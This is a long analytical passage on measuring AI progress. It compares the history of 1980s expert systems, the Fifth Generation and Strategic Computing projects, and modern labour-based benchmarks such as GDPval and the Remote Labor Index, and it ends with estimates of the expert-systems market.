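One language model can plainly do a wider range of tasks than one expert system. The same model can answer questions about tax and about steel beams, for which EMYCIN's users had to build separate programs. It will also usually advise replacing a cholera patient's fluids. Senator describes language models as another way to capture knowledge, which they learn from text on the internet. Nobody has checked this knowledge and some of it is wrong, but it is extensive, and no engineer had to interview an expert to get it.

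Some researchers think this breadth already settles the question. In an early 2026 commentary in *Nature*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, and the linguist Leon Bergen argued that today's AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards and with fair comparisons to humans, as Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports.

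Sceptics answer that a system can do many things without being able to learn new ones. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, mastered 57 Atari video games, but it had to train separately on each and could not have played another game without training on that one too. In 2025 sceptics commonly said that language models lacked abilities such as planning long tasks made up of smaller ones, learning after training had ended, picking up an idea from a few examples, coping with novelty, and working reliably enough that nobody had to check the results.

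Parts of that list became outdated in 2026. On planning, the evaluation group METR reported in November that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. The figure in March 2025 was about one hour, although METR has since moved to harder tasks.

In late 2025, a sceptic could still say that language models helped mathematicians search for existing results but did not find new proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which computations are hard. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

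The complaint about reliability has held up better. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. METR's 27 hours is not directly comparable with OpenAI's figures, because the tasks and models differ. But METR's tasks had answers that evaluators could check, unlike much everyday work. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

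Learning after training is the hardest item to judge. A language model's internal connection strengths normally stay fixed after release, but the model can still use information it meets during a task. If the householder with the cold radiators mentions the plumber's visit, the model can take it into account at once, which the three-rule heating adviser could not do. A month later, the model will know about the visit only if other software has saved a note of it. Language models meet this requirement at least partly if such notes count as learning, but not if the system itself must improve with experience.

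### The charge that the definition keeps moving

Critics of the generality yardstick say that there is no agreed measure of generality, and that AI sceptics change the definition whenever a system succeeds. Daring Fireball (2016) reproduces a remark, usually credited to the AI historian Pamela McCorduck, that each time somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied, "That's not thinking." If sceptics can always say this, no paradigm can pass, and a forecaster learns nothing from expert systems' failure to do so.

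The charge of redefining intelligence after a machine succeeds is sometimes unfair. People who stopped treating chess as a sign of intelligence could explain how Deep Blue won and why its method would not help it write a letter. A change of definition is suspect when the critic's only reason for it is the machine's success. "It only searched" is a good explanation of Deep Blue but a much less convincing one for a system that both proves theorems and drafts contracts.

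A fairer test is to use a definition that somebody wrote down before the systems existed. McCarthy's paper offers one. Besides predicting the effects of a treatment, he listed abilities that a more advanced medical program might need, including these:

- keeping track of events that happen at the same time, such as fluid loss during a course of antibiotics
- reasoning about what other people know, for example that Dr Smith will know about cholera because he specialises in tropical medicine
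- reasoning about what people want and believe, for example that a patient will refuse a bad-tasting medicine unless someone convinces him that it is necessary
- everyday physics, such as knowing that a dropped glass will break and that the water will not splash ten feet

MYCIN had none of these abilities. A language model in 2026 can answer written questions about all of them, though it makes mistakes. McCarthy called extending the understanding of common sense the key problem facing AI. By that standard, the change since the 1980s is large, and he could not have chosen the standard to suit language models.

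Other old standards give different results. Nilsson's office robot has to carry things around a building, which a model that only produces text cannot attempt. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, so Kurzweil could win with a system that would be useless for the office robot's errands. Hayes and Ford rejected the Turing test as a measure of AI's progress. Nilsson later proposed an "employment test", based on the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.

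Official measures do not solve the problem. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ranks systems built for particular tasks below general-purpose ones on its scale of AI language ability. It puts Apple's Siri at level 2, citing its weak knowledge and reasoning compared with ChatGPT. But the same assessment lists a lack of advanced reasoning among AI's remaining limits, which is hard to defend after the mathematical results of 2026.

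The objection therefore matters more for some paradigms than for others. Expert systems fail McCarthy's, Nilsson's and Kapor's tests, so the missing definition doesn't change the verdict on them. But two forecasters can agree on every result from 2026 and still disagree about whether language models are general, if one counts the tasks the models can do and the other asks whether they can learn a job.

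## The case for judging each paradigm by what its builders promised

One way to avoid disputes over what counts as general is to judge each paradigm by whether it did what its builders said it would do. This seems fair, because it doesn't fault a paradigm for failing at something its builders never promised, and it requires no theory of intelligence. A forecaster does have to research the history to find out what the builders said.

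### What AI researchers predicted, and when

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) examined whether past errors should change forecasts today. He read or skimmed several histories of the field, then tracked down the original sources of many published predictions to read them in context. He looked mainly for forecasts of human-level machine intelligence.

By his account, hype of this kind peaked between 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and 1973. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that in a "visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be taking on the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved a similar guess to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially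 solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

Some of the best-known predictions were less extravagant than their reputation suggests. People often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also misstated Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected adult-level machine intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

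After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered the earlier predictions. Muehlhauser concludes that the next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mainly about useful, narrow expert systems, though he calls the evidence mixed. The AI historian Daniel Crevier recalled thinking at the time that broad AI might be many years off, but that programs that captured an expert's decisions on one narrow task seemed close. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened by comparing genuine machine intelligence with the Industrial Revolution, but most of it dealt with how hard it was to get even simple programs to work.

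Muehlhauser also points to a collection of 65 published forecasts, only three of which predicted human-level AI and date from 1971 to 1992. All three extrapolated trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. This evidence is weaker than it looks because about 70 percent of the collection comes from the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser acknowledges that collectors with different contacts might have found different forecasts. Because the collection covers only published forecasts, it would also omit what salesmen told customers in the 1980s.

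### Whether expert systems broke a promise

If this reading of the 1980s is right, it weakens LeCun's complaint that each generation of AI enthusiasts wrongly expected human-level machines soon. On this view, expert systems were sold to do specific jobs, such as configuring computers, with no promise of general intelligence, so they should not count against forecasts made today. The evidence for LeCun's pattern would then come mostly from mistaken forecasts made between 1956 and 1973.

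The argument answers only the claim that AI researchers always overpromise. Someone who looks at what each paradigm achieved can still say that writing rules by hand did not lead to general competence, whatever anyone expected of it. Cyc is also a problem for the argument, because Lenat aimed for breadth from the start.

### The Fifth Generation project

Other promises from the period were also larger than the phrase "narrow expert systems" suggests. Feigenbaum's claim that a few hundred rules could match a professional's judgement was fairly modest, but he and the AI historian Pamela McCorduck made much bolder claims when they wrote about Japan's plans. In *The fifth generation*, a magazine excerpt from their 1983 book, Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984) described computers that would learn, make decisions and do other things that people had thought required human reason. They expected the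 machines to raise the productivity of professionals and clerks "by orders of magnitude". They also called reasoning machines a "singularity", an unprecedented event that makes prediction unreliable, and imagined universal access to a machine intelligence "faster, deeper, better than human intelligence".

This is close to a promise of transformative AI, and it came from a pioneer of expert systems. It had no firm date, though, and the authors were partly passing on the Japanese planners' hopes.

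The planners made both grand and modest promises. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, quotes Tohru Moto-oka, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the project's main committee, as writing that the systems' intelligence would improve "to match that of a human being". The technical targets Gaines reviews were much more modest. They included an image system that could store about 100,000 pictures and retrieve any of them within a tenth of a second, a program that played Go like a good amateur, and a machine that could perform 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second. Gaines thought most of the targets were reasonable and described those for speech recognition as not very demanding.

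In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), written while Japan's Fifth Generation project was still new, John McCarthy noted that its central phrase, "knowledge information processing", promised important advances but was "noncommittal about specific performance". He had little doubt that the engineers would build their parallel machines, in which many processors work on a problem at once. He was less confident about common sense, because it required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT, the Tokyo institute that ran the project, he asked who was working on common sense and learned that nobody was.

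A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought the project's ambition depended on what one meant by intelligence. By the standards Simon and Allen Newell seemed to hold in the 1950s, little remained to be done. But if words like "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings, the prospects for full success were very dim.

The project soon narrowed its goals. Laws (1984), in *Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, summarised a newspaper report that the project had drastically cut its budget for vision, speech understanding and translation. Officials replied that it was only natural to narrow goals that had been vague to begin with. When the project had about three years left, the Los Angeles Times (1989) quoted its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, as very satisfied with progress, and a critic who pointed out that the planned 1,000 processors had become 64.

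Money explains part of this. In 1981 the government spoke of spending about $450 million, roughly 100 billion yen at the time. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total investment at 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million. That was nearly the full amount in dollars, but because the yen had risen so much, it was only a little over half in yen, the currency ICOT mostly spent. The planners had also expected companies to at least match the government's money, but by April 1984 the companies had lent staff and contributed no cash (Creative Computing, 1984).

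In June 1992 the project received two very different verdicts. The *New York Times* reported, in a story reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, that it was ending without having met many of its ambitious goals or produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, who had believed in the project's approach, reread his own description of its goals from ten years earlier and concluded that ICOT had fully achieved them (Shapiro 1992). The goals were to develop an integrated system of hardware and software for the major applications of the next decade, and to raise Japan's prestige. He admitted that ICOT had not shown its programming method to be clearly superior, and that the commercial applications he had hoped for had not appeared.

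Shapiro judged the project as engineering, while the newspaper judged it by the vision that had frightened American industry. *Aim of the Project*, a later statement from the institute, supports Shapiro's reading. It defines the aim as a new computer technology that combined knowledge processing with parallel processing, a much more modest goal than matching a human being.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

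The US Defense Department began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. DARPA, which ran it, promised a self-driving land vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. It also paid for research on the abilities these machines would need, including vision and speech recognition.

Such promises are easier to check than Moto-oka's or DARPA's arrangements with researchers in the 1960s. According to the National Research Council, a project at MIT in that decade spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives. Nobody could have shown that MIT had broken a promise, whereas the Strategic Computing vehicle was plainly not ready for soldiers when DARPA dropped it.

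Many people regarded the speech recognition programme that DARPA funded in the early 1970s as a failure. By 1988, with DARPA's support, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had built Sphinx, a program with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words that recognised continuous speech from people it had not been trained on. The initiative failed at its showpiece but made real progress on speech recognition. DARPA did not promise general intelligence in any of the initiative's three military applications, although a vehicle that can cope with unfamiliar country needs more of it than a program that configures computers.

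### Which expectations were too high

Drew McDermott warned of an "AI winter" at a panel in August 1984, when both programmes were young. The panel's transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), shows fairly clearly what worried the speakers.

Drew McDermott asked whether businesses, the military and other customers expected too much of AI. In his worst case, DARPA's vehicles would fail to roll, Japan's government would give up on computing, every startup would fail, and sponsors would refuse to fund anything connected with AI. He thought even a milder version of this was unlikely. The disappointment he described was about products and budgets, and he did not mention a missed date for human-level AI.

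Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried that large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had little training in the field. When those groups produced less than expected, he said, company presidents would complain to senior people at the Defense Department. He also worried that researchers themselves now expected too little, and that they had turned to building products and forgotten that they were nowhere near explaining intelligence.

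John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had led the development of XCON and is not to be confused with Drew McDermott, gave the panel's most reassuring account of customers. He listed four things people might get wrong: which tasks AI programs could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, and how often a finished program would make mistakes. He did not think disappointment on any of these would drive sponsors away. When customers brought him a problem, he said, he was often the one who suggested the more ambitious use. An audience member asked which expert systems other than XCON had succeeded in the previous five years. John McDermott named several, but said he did not know how the companies outside DEC were using them.

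Most of this supports Muehlhauser's reading, since the experts were worrying about whether narrow programs would work as advertised. But two speakers described people who expected more. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University complained of a widespread belief that simple designs could do anything, given 30,000 rules or faster machines. Schank described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer thought it would be terrific to put everything a person knows into a computer and have it be just like that person. When Schank said that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems were.

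So some customers thought they were being promised something like a person, even if few researchers had promised that. The funding collapse that followed also shows that disappointment over narrow products alone can cause a bust, even if a field never promised general intelligence.

### Whose promise, and how modest

The promises varied so much that a forecaster can reach almost any verdict on the 1980s by choosing whose to count.

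| Source of the promise | What it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Feigenbaum, on rules | A few hundred rules can match a professional in a narrow field | Partly kept, for example by MYCIN |
| Feigenbaum and McCorduck | Reasoning machines that transform science, work and war | Not kept, though the date was vague |
| Japan's technical plan | Fast inference machines, plus vision, speech and translation | Machines built, with much of the rest cut back |
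| DARPA | A self-driving vehicle and other military systems | Vehicle abandoned, but progress in speech recognition |
| Lenat, on Cyc | A program with enough common sense to learn by reading | Not kept |

This yardstick also rewards modest promises. Suppose one team promises a program that will do all of a law firm's work in five years and delivers one that does half. Another promises a program that numbers the pages of contracts and delivers it on time. Only the second team kept its promise, but a forecaster of transformative AI should pay much more attention to the first.

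Builders can also lower their promises as they go, and a group that does so early enough can hardly fail when judged by them. At the 1984 panel, an audience member from one of America's largest companies described "expectation management" there. The company's four-person AI group was already replacing the phrase "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to stop saying "AI".

### What today's laboratories promise

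Most of today's AI laboratories have made ambitious claims. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence, which the company aims to bring about safely, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026, but could also take much longer. These statements are much closer to what Simon and Good said than to what sellers of expert systems usually promised.

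Dropping expert systems from the record therefore helps the laboratories less than it appears to, because they still resemble the researchers of 1956 to 1973, who made the same kind of promise and missed their dates. The laboratories also have products to sell and investors to persuade, which is a reason to discount what they say. Their dates can also be hard to test, because nothing that happens in 2026 can disprove a forecast of "as early as 2026".

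Past broken promises are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of dates, but whether they are also a reason to distrust the technology depends on why the earlier researchers failed. Muehlhauser half expected poor arguments when he read Dreyfus's 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, but afterward he thought its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He was not sure he would have believed them at the time.

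Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also had doubts. In 1961 he said that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a different type of computer, one in which no single component had an easily described job and large groups of components produced the behaviour together. A modern neural network fits that description fairly well, even though it usually runs as software on more conventional chips. Simon's missed deadline is therefore weak evidence against neural networks in particular, since Shannon and Dreyfus had already given reasons to doubt the methods Simon was relying on.

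## Measures that combine pay with generality

Some researchers have proposed judging AI by the share of all paid work it can do, because builders can change what they promise but cannot easily change which tasks people are already paid to do. Only paid tasks count, so skills that no employer wants add nothing to the score. A high score also requires breadth, because no single occupation makes up much of the economy. A machine that could do nearly all paid work would be both enormously valuable and general by most definitions.

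### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), a paper that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length. AI programs would have to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and progress would be the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

Nilsson's examples, taken from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs, included financial examiner, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. He expected some colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those jobs, so human-level AI must be able to do them too.

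To score a machine, an examiner would go down the list of jobs, decide whether an employer would accept the machine's work in each, and calculate the percentage it passed. Nilsson's definition leaves open how much each job should count. A simple count gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople, who are far more numerous. Weighting each job by its number of workers or its wages would correct this and bring the test very close to Karnofsky's condition about the world's jobs and wages, though Nilsson, unlike Karnofsky, did not mention cost.

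The score also does not distinguish one system that can do 1,500 jobs from 1,500 programs that can do one job each, so a large enough library of expert systems could pass in principle. Nilsson, who had argued in 1995 that the field was returning to generality, called instead for general-purpose, "educable" systems that would start with built-in abilities and then learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs that humans do.

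One reason to prefer a single system is the cost of building many. In his slides for a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) quoted Alan Turing's point that a universal computer removes the need to build a different machine for each job, because programming replaces the engineering. Expert systems showed how expensive that programming could be. A teachable system would replace much of it with instruction. But Nilsson listed "educating" child-like programs as only one of six approaches to human-level AI, and said that people would have to wait and see which succeeded.

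The list of jobs also changes. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the electronic calculator, which took over the work of people employed to do sums. Those people could train for other work that the calculator could not do. A library of special-purpose programs has the same weakness, so its score would fall as new occupations appeared, whereas a system that can learn a job could keep up.

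### Scoring a narrow product and a broad one

Suppose a country has 10 million workers who each earn $50,000 a year, for a total wage bill of $500 billion. A thousand firms build equipment to order, and each employs ten order clerks, who spend a fifth of their time checking that the parts in an order fit together. The country has no other order clerks. An expert system does this checking perfectly, and every firm pays $40,000 a year for it. At each firm, the system does the work of two clerks, which would otherwise cost $100,000 a year.

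A language model can do a tenth of the tasks in every job, measured by working time, though it does nothing perfectly from start to finish. A subscription costs $240 a year per worker, and 1 percent of workers subscribe in the first year.

| | Expert system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the first year | $40 million | $24 million |
| Revenue if everyone who could use it bought it | $40 million | $2.4 billion |
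| Employment test, counting whole jobs | 0% | 0% |
| Employment test, counting paid working time | 0.02% | 10% |

The expert system leads on first-year revenue. On the employment test, when it counts working time, the model leads by a factor of 500 even before it has sold any subscriptions, because the test measures what a system can do. Revenue reflects the model's lead only as the model spreads, and even then understates it, because the model's price is a small fraction of the wages for the work it can do.

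Nilsson's own wording counts jobs, so both products score zero. The model would still score zero if it improved enough to do 90 percent of every job, and its score could then jump to 100 percent with the last improvement. Counting working time would show that progress earlier, but it treats the hours in a job as separable, when an employer may still need a person for the last tenth of the work.

### OpenAI's definition and the $100 billion threshold

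OpenAI's charter sets a similar standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI): outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. This is stricter than Nilsson's standard because machines must do better than people, not just acceptable work, but looser because it requires most work instead of all of it. It also leaves the weighting unclear, since "most" could refer to tasks, hours or wages.

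This vagueness mattered because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI in exchange for rights to its technology, and those rights were to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording over the years. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed the year before that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

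Reports differ on whether profit was the whole definition, and the companies had not published the agreement. According to Heise's *General artificial intelligence*, a model meets the definition if it generates at least $100 billion in profit. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the agreement kept the requirement that systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and added a profit requirement. If both conditions applied, a narrow product could not have met the definition however much it earned.

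Profit alone would be a poor test of generality. A company that made $10 billion a year from a program that only prepares tax returns would have $100 billion in total profits after ten years. Conversely, if two companies offered equally general systems and cut their prices to the cost of running them, neither would make a profit. Profits depend on competition and costs as well as on what a product can do. The $100 billion figure also came from what early investors were entitled to receive, not from an estimate of what a general system would earn.

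The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a claim or until 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026 they announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The companies had tried a profit figure and an expert panel before settling on fixed dates.

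### GDPval

Testing models on samples of paid work comes closer to what the charter describes. OpenAI did this in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), starting with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP. Within each sector, it chose the occupations that earn the most in total wages and are mostly digital, meaning that at least 60 percent of their tasks, weighted for importance and frequency, can be done on a computer. This gave 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

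Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, for a total of 1,320. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or report. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a price quote that meets certain international standards.

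Other experts in the same occupation judged the results on a subset of 220 tasks. They saw the request and ranked the unlabelled pieces of work, taking more than an hour over each comparison. The blinding was imperfect because the models had recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time.

In the first round, the judges rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent, with 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

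A score of 74 percent means that judges usually liked the model's version at least as well as the expert's, on tasks that an expert had already chosen and fully described. It does not mean that the model could do 74 percent of the work in those occupations. In an office, finding out what the task is can take much of the effort. The models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context.

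### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from past freelance work rather than tasks devised by experts. Mazeika and colleagues bought samples from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, along with the accompanying instructions and files. After removing unsuitable material, they had 240 projects, including architectural plans, product animations, music, games and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional 29 hours and cost $633, although half had cost $200 or less.

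Three human evaluators compared each AI product with the freelancer's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work they had ordered. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that passed.

When the researchers published the index in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5 percent of projects. Agents delivered corrupted files, drawings made of basic geometric shapes, and an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Because every project had a real price, the researchers could also add up what an agent would have earned. Manus would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent, which is lower than its pass rate because the projects it completed paid less than average. The dollar total is the closest measure in either benchmark to a wage-weighted employment test.

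GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appeared in the same month, but the best score on GDPval was almost 20 times the best score on the index. This is partly because they test different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well, whereas Brand and Burnham note that the index leans towards multimedia because evaluators must be able to judge the results by looking or listening. Both scores therefore depend on which tasks the researchers chose, and neither measures the share of paid work that AI can do.

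Scores on the index have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. Improvements to the test set-up explain some of the increase. Agents in the first round had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work before submission. But Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4 percent after an earlier upgrade, and Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round, although with a larger budget. Most of the recent gain therefore probably comes from better models.

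The July results include a warning about replacing human judges with automated ones. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, nearly three times the score from human judges. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

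The Center for AI Safety also found that an agent's chance of success did not fall as projects got longer. Models could take minutes to finish some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music that a skilled person could write down quickly. METR's time horizons, which rank tasks by how long they take people, are a useful measure of progress in software, but they therefore do not show how much other paid work AI can do.

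### Physical work

Neither benchmark includes the work of dishwashers or roofers' helpers. A model could score 100 percent on both benchmarks and still be unable to do a large share of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that physical tasks robots can already perform make up 34 percent of US working hours and three-quarters of all physical tasks, though robots can mostly do them only in limited settings. Driving and warehouse work are highly exposed to robots, while nursing and general repair are not. About 80 percent of job tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to robots or language models.

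According to the same research, robots are cost-competitive with human workers for just 0.3 percent of job tasks, and the share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent if robot prices fall as they have in the past. Machines could score high on physical work today if an examiner followed Nilsson and ignored cost, but they would score almost nothing if the examiner added Karnofsky's condition about cost. The 40-year estimate would be too long if AI made robots much cheaper to design and build.

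Physical work matters less for some routes to transformative AI. An AI that met Karnofsky's first condition by replacing human scientists would not need to wash dishes, though it might need to run laboratories.

### Tasks and whole jobs

Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but do not think even perfect scores would mean AI could replace whole professions. Both benchmarks give a model everything it needs at the start and judge what it hands in at the end, whereas employees have to ask what a client meant, search years of old files, and fit their work to company policy. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time delegating them and checking the results, as programmers already do.

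In *We tried to automate Epoch*, their Epoch AI colleagues Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) ran a more realistic test. They gave models tasks that Epoch staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. The models had to gather context and use tools on their own. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In an earlier attempt by another Epoch researcher, Anson Ho, AI had failed every task. That is fast progress, but a score of 65 percent doesn't mean the models can do 65 percent of the job, since a colleague would have to check all the work of an employee who got a third of each report wrong.

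Any estimate of the share of all paid work that AI can do is also an extrapolation from a small and lopsided sample, with most of the testing in fields where AI is already strong. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI benchmarks with the US government's database of occupations. Using a minimum of five test questions per task, it finds that the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5 percent, and at least one task in 208 of 923 occupations. They cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

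### Law and custom

An AI that could do a job might still not be used for it, because a law may require a licensed person to sign a document or customers may want a human. Anthropic lists regulations and preferences, along with price, among the barriers to automation by robots. Patwardhan and colleagues, like Hanson, note that past technologies spread slowly, but they treat this as a reason to measure ability directly, because figures on use and growth arrive late.

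That is reasonable if the aim is early warning. Forecasting when the economy will change also requires an estimate of the delay, which the employment test does not provide. The delay is probably shorter for work that a company can hand over without outside permission, such as writing its own software, than for prescribing drugs.

What people are used to can also affect the score itself, because Nilsson's standard is whether a machine does a job *acceptably*. Suppose a program works as a marriage and family counselor, one of the jobs on his list. Experienced counselors rate its advice as excellent, but half the couples leave when they learn that no person is involved. An examiner who judged the advice would pass the program, but one who judged by whether clients stayed might not. The score would then rise if people got used to the idea, even if the program had not improved.

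## How much money expert systems made, and what became of them

Nobody in the 1980s measured what share of paid work machines could do, so the commercial record of expert systems consists of sums of money. Popular histories mix up three kinds. Vendor revenue is what sellers of AI products and services took in. Buyers' savings are what customers gained by using the systems. Investment is what companies, venture capitalists and governments spent in the hope of later gains.

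Suppose an insurance company spends $800,000 in one year on staff to build a system that checks claims, and $60,000 on a program for writing the rules. That year its investment is $860,000, the vendor's revenue is $60,000, and the savings are zero because the system is not ready. Three years later the system prevents $2 million a year in mistaken payments, while the vendor receives $5,000 a year for maintenance. The size of this business could accurately be given as $5,000, $860,000 or $2 million, depending on whether one counts vendor revenue, investment or savings.

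### Where the billion-dollar figures come from

Sales of expert systems came to $74 million in 1985, according to Phillips's *If It Works, It's Not AI* (1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s. Popular histories often say that the market for AI reached $1 billion that year, more than ten times as much. Senator also gives a figure of about $1 billion for 1985, but as an estimate of annual investment.

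Both numbers can be right, because companies such as IBM, General Electric and General Motors developed systems for their own use, and the salaries of the people who built them counted as investment but not as any vendor's revenue. Outside investors spent far less. *The Commercial Application of Expert Systems Technology*, Tim Johnson's summary of a 1984 report by the British research firm Ovum, put research funding for expert systems in the United States and Britain at about $60 million that year and venture capital at about $20 million.

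Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes an AI industry that grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but it counts robots, vision systems and specialised hardware along with expert systems. In 1986, predictions for the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion, in the magazine *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. Phillips found that actual revenue averaged around $400 million, and warned that even reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year.

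The most detailed count from the period is in *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of a monthly newsletter for managers published by Cutter Information Corp. The newsletter's staff asked vendors about their sales, talked to customers, and adjusted the numbers until they were roughly consistent. They did not believe any specific number was correct, but they were confident about the overall picture. The table shows their estimates for American sellers of tools for building expert systems.

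| Source of vendors' income | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Small tools for personal computers | $11 million | $6.5 million |
| Mid-sized tools | $22.5 million | $23.5 million |
| Mainframe tools | $11 million | $22 million |
| Tools written in the Lisp language | $20 million | $22.5 million |
| Tools for one kind of problem | $3 million | $6 million |
| Consulting by the same companies | $20.3 million | $24.2 million |
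| Total | $87.8 million | $104.7 million |

The total is rough. The same issue of the newsletter puts 1989 sales of mid-sized tools at about $30 million, which would raise the total to roughly $113 million. The count also omits computers, ready-made applications, and consulting by general software firms. The newsletter's staff guessed that this consulting was worth more than $20 million. Ovum's estimate of the market was about twice as high, but the staff thought it overlooked discounts. Vendor revenue in the United States was therefore probably between $100 million and $200 million in 1989.

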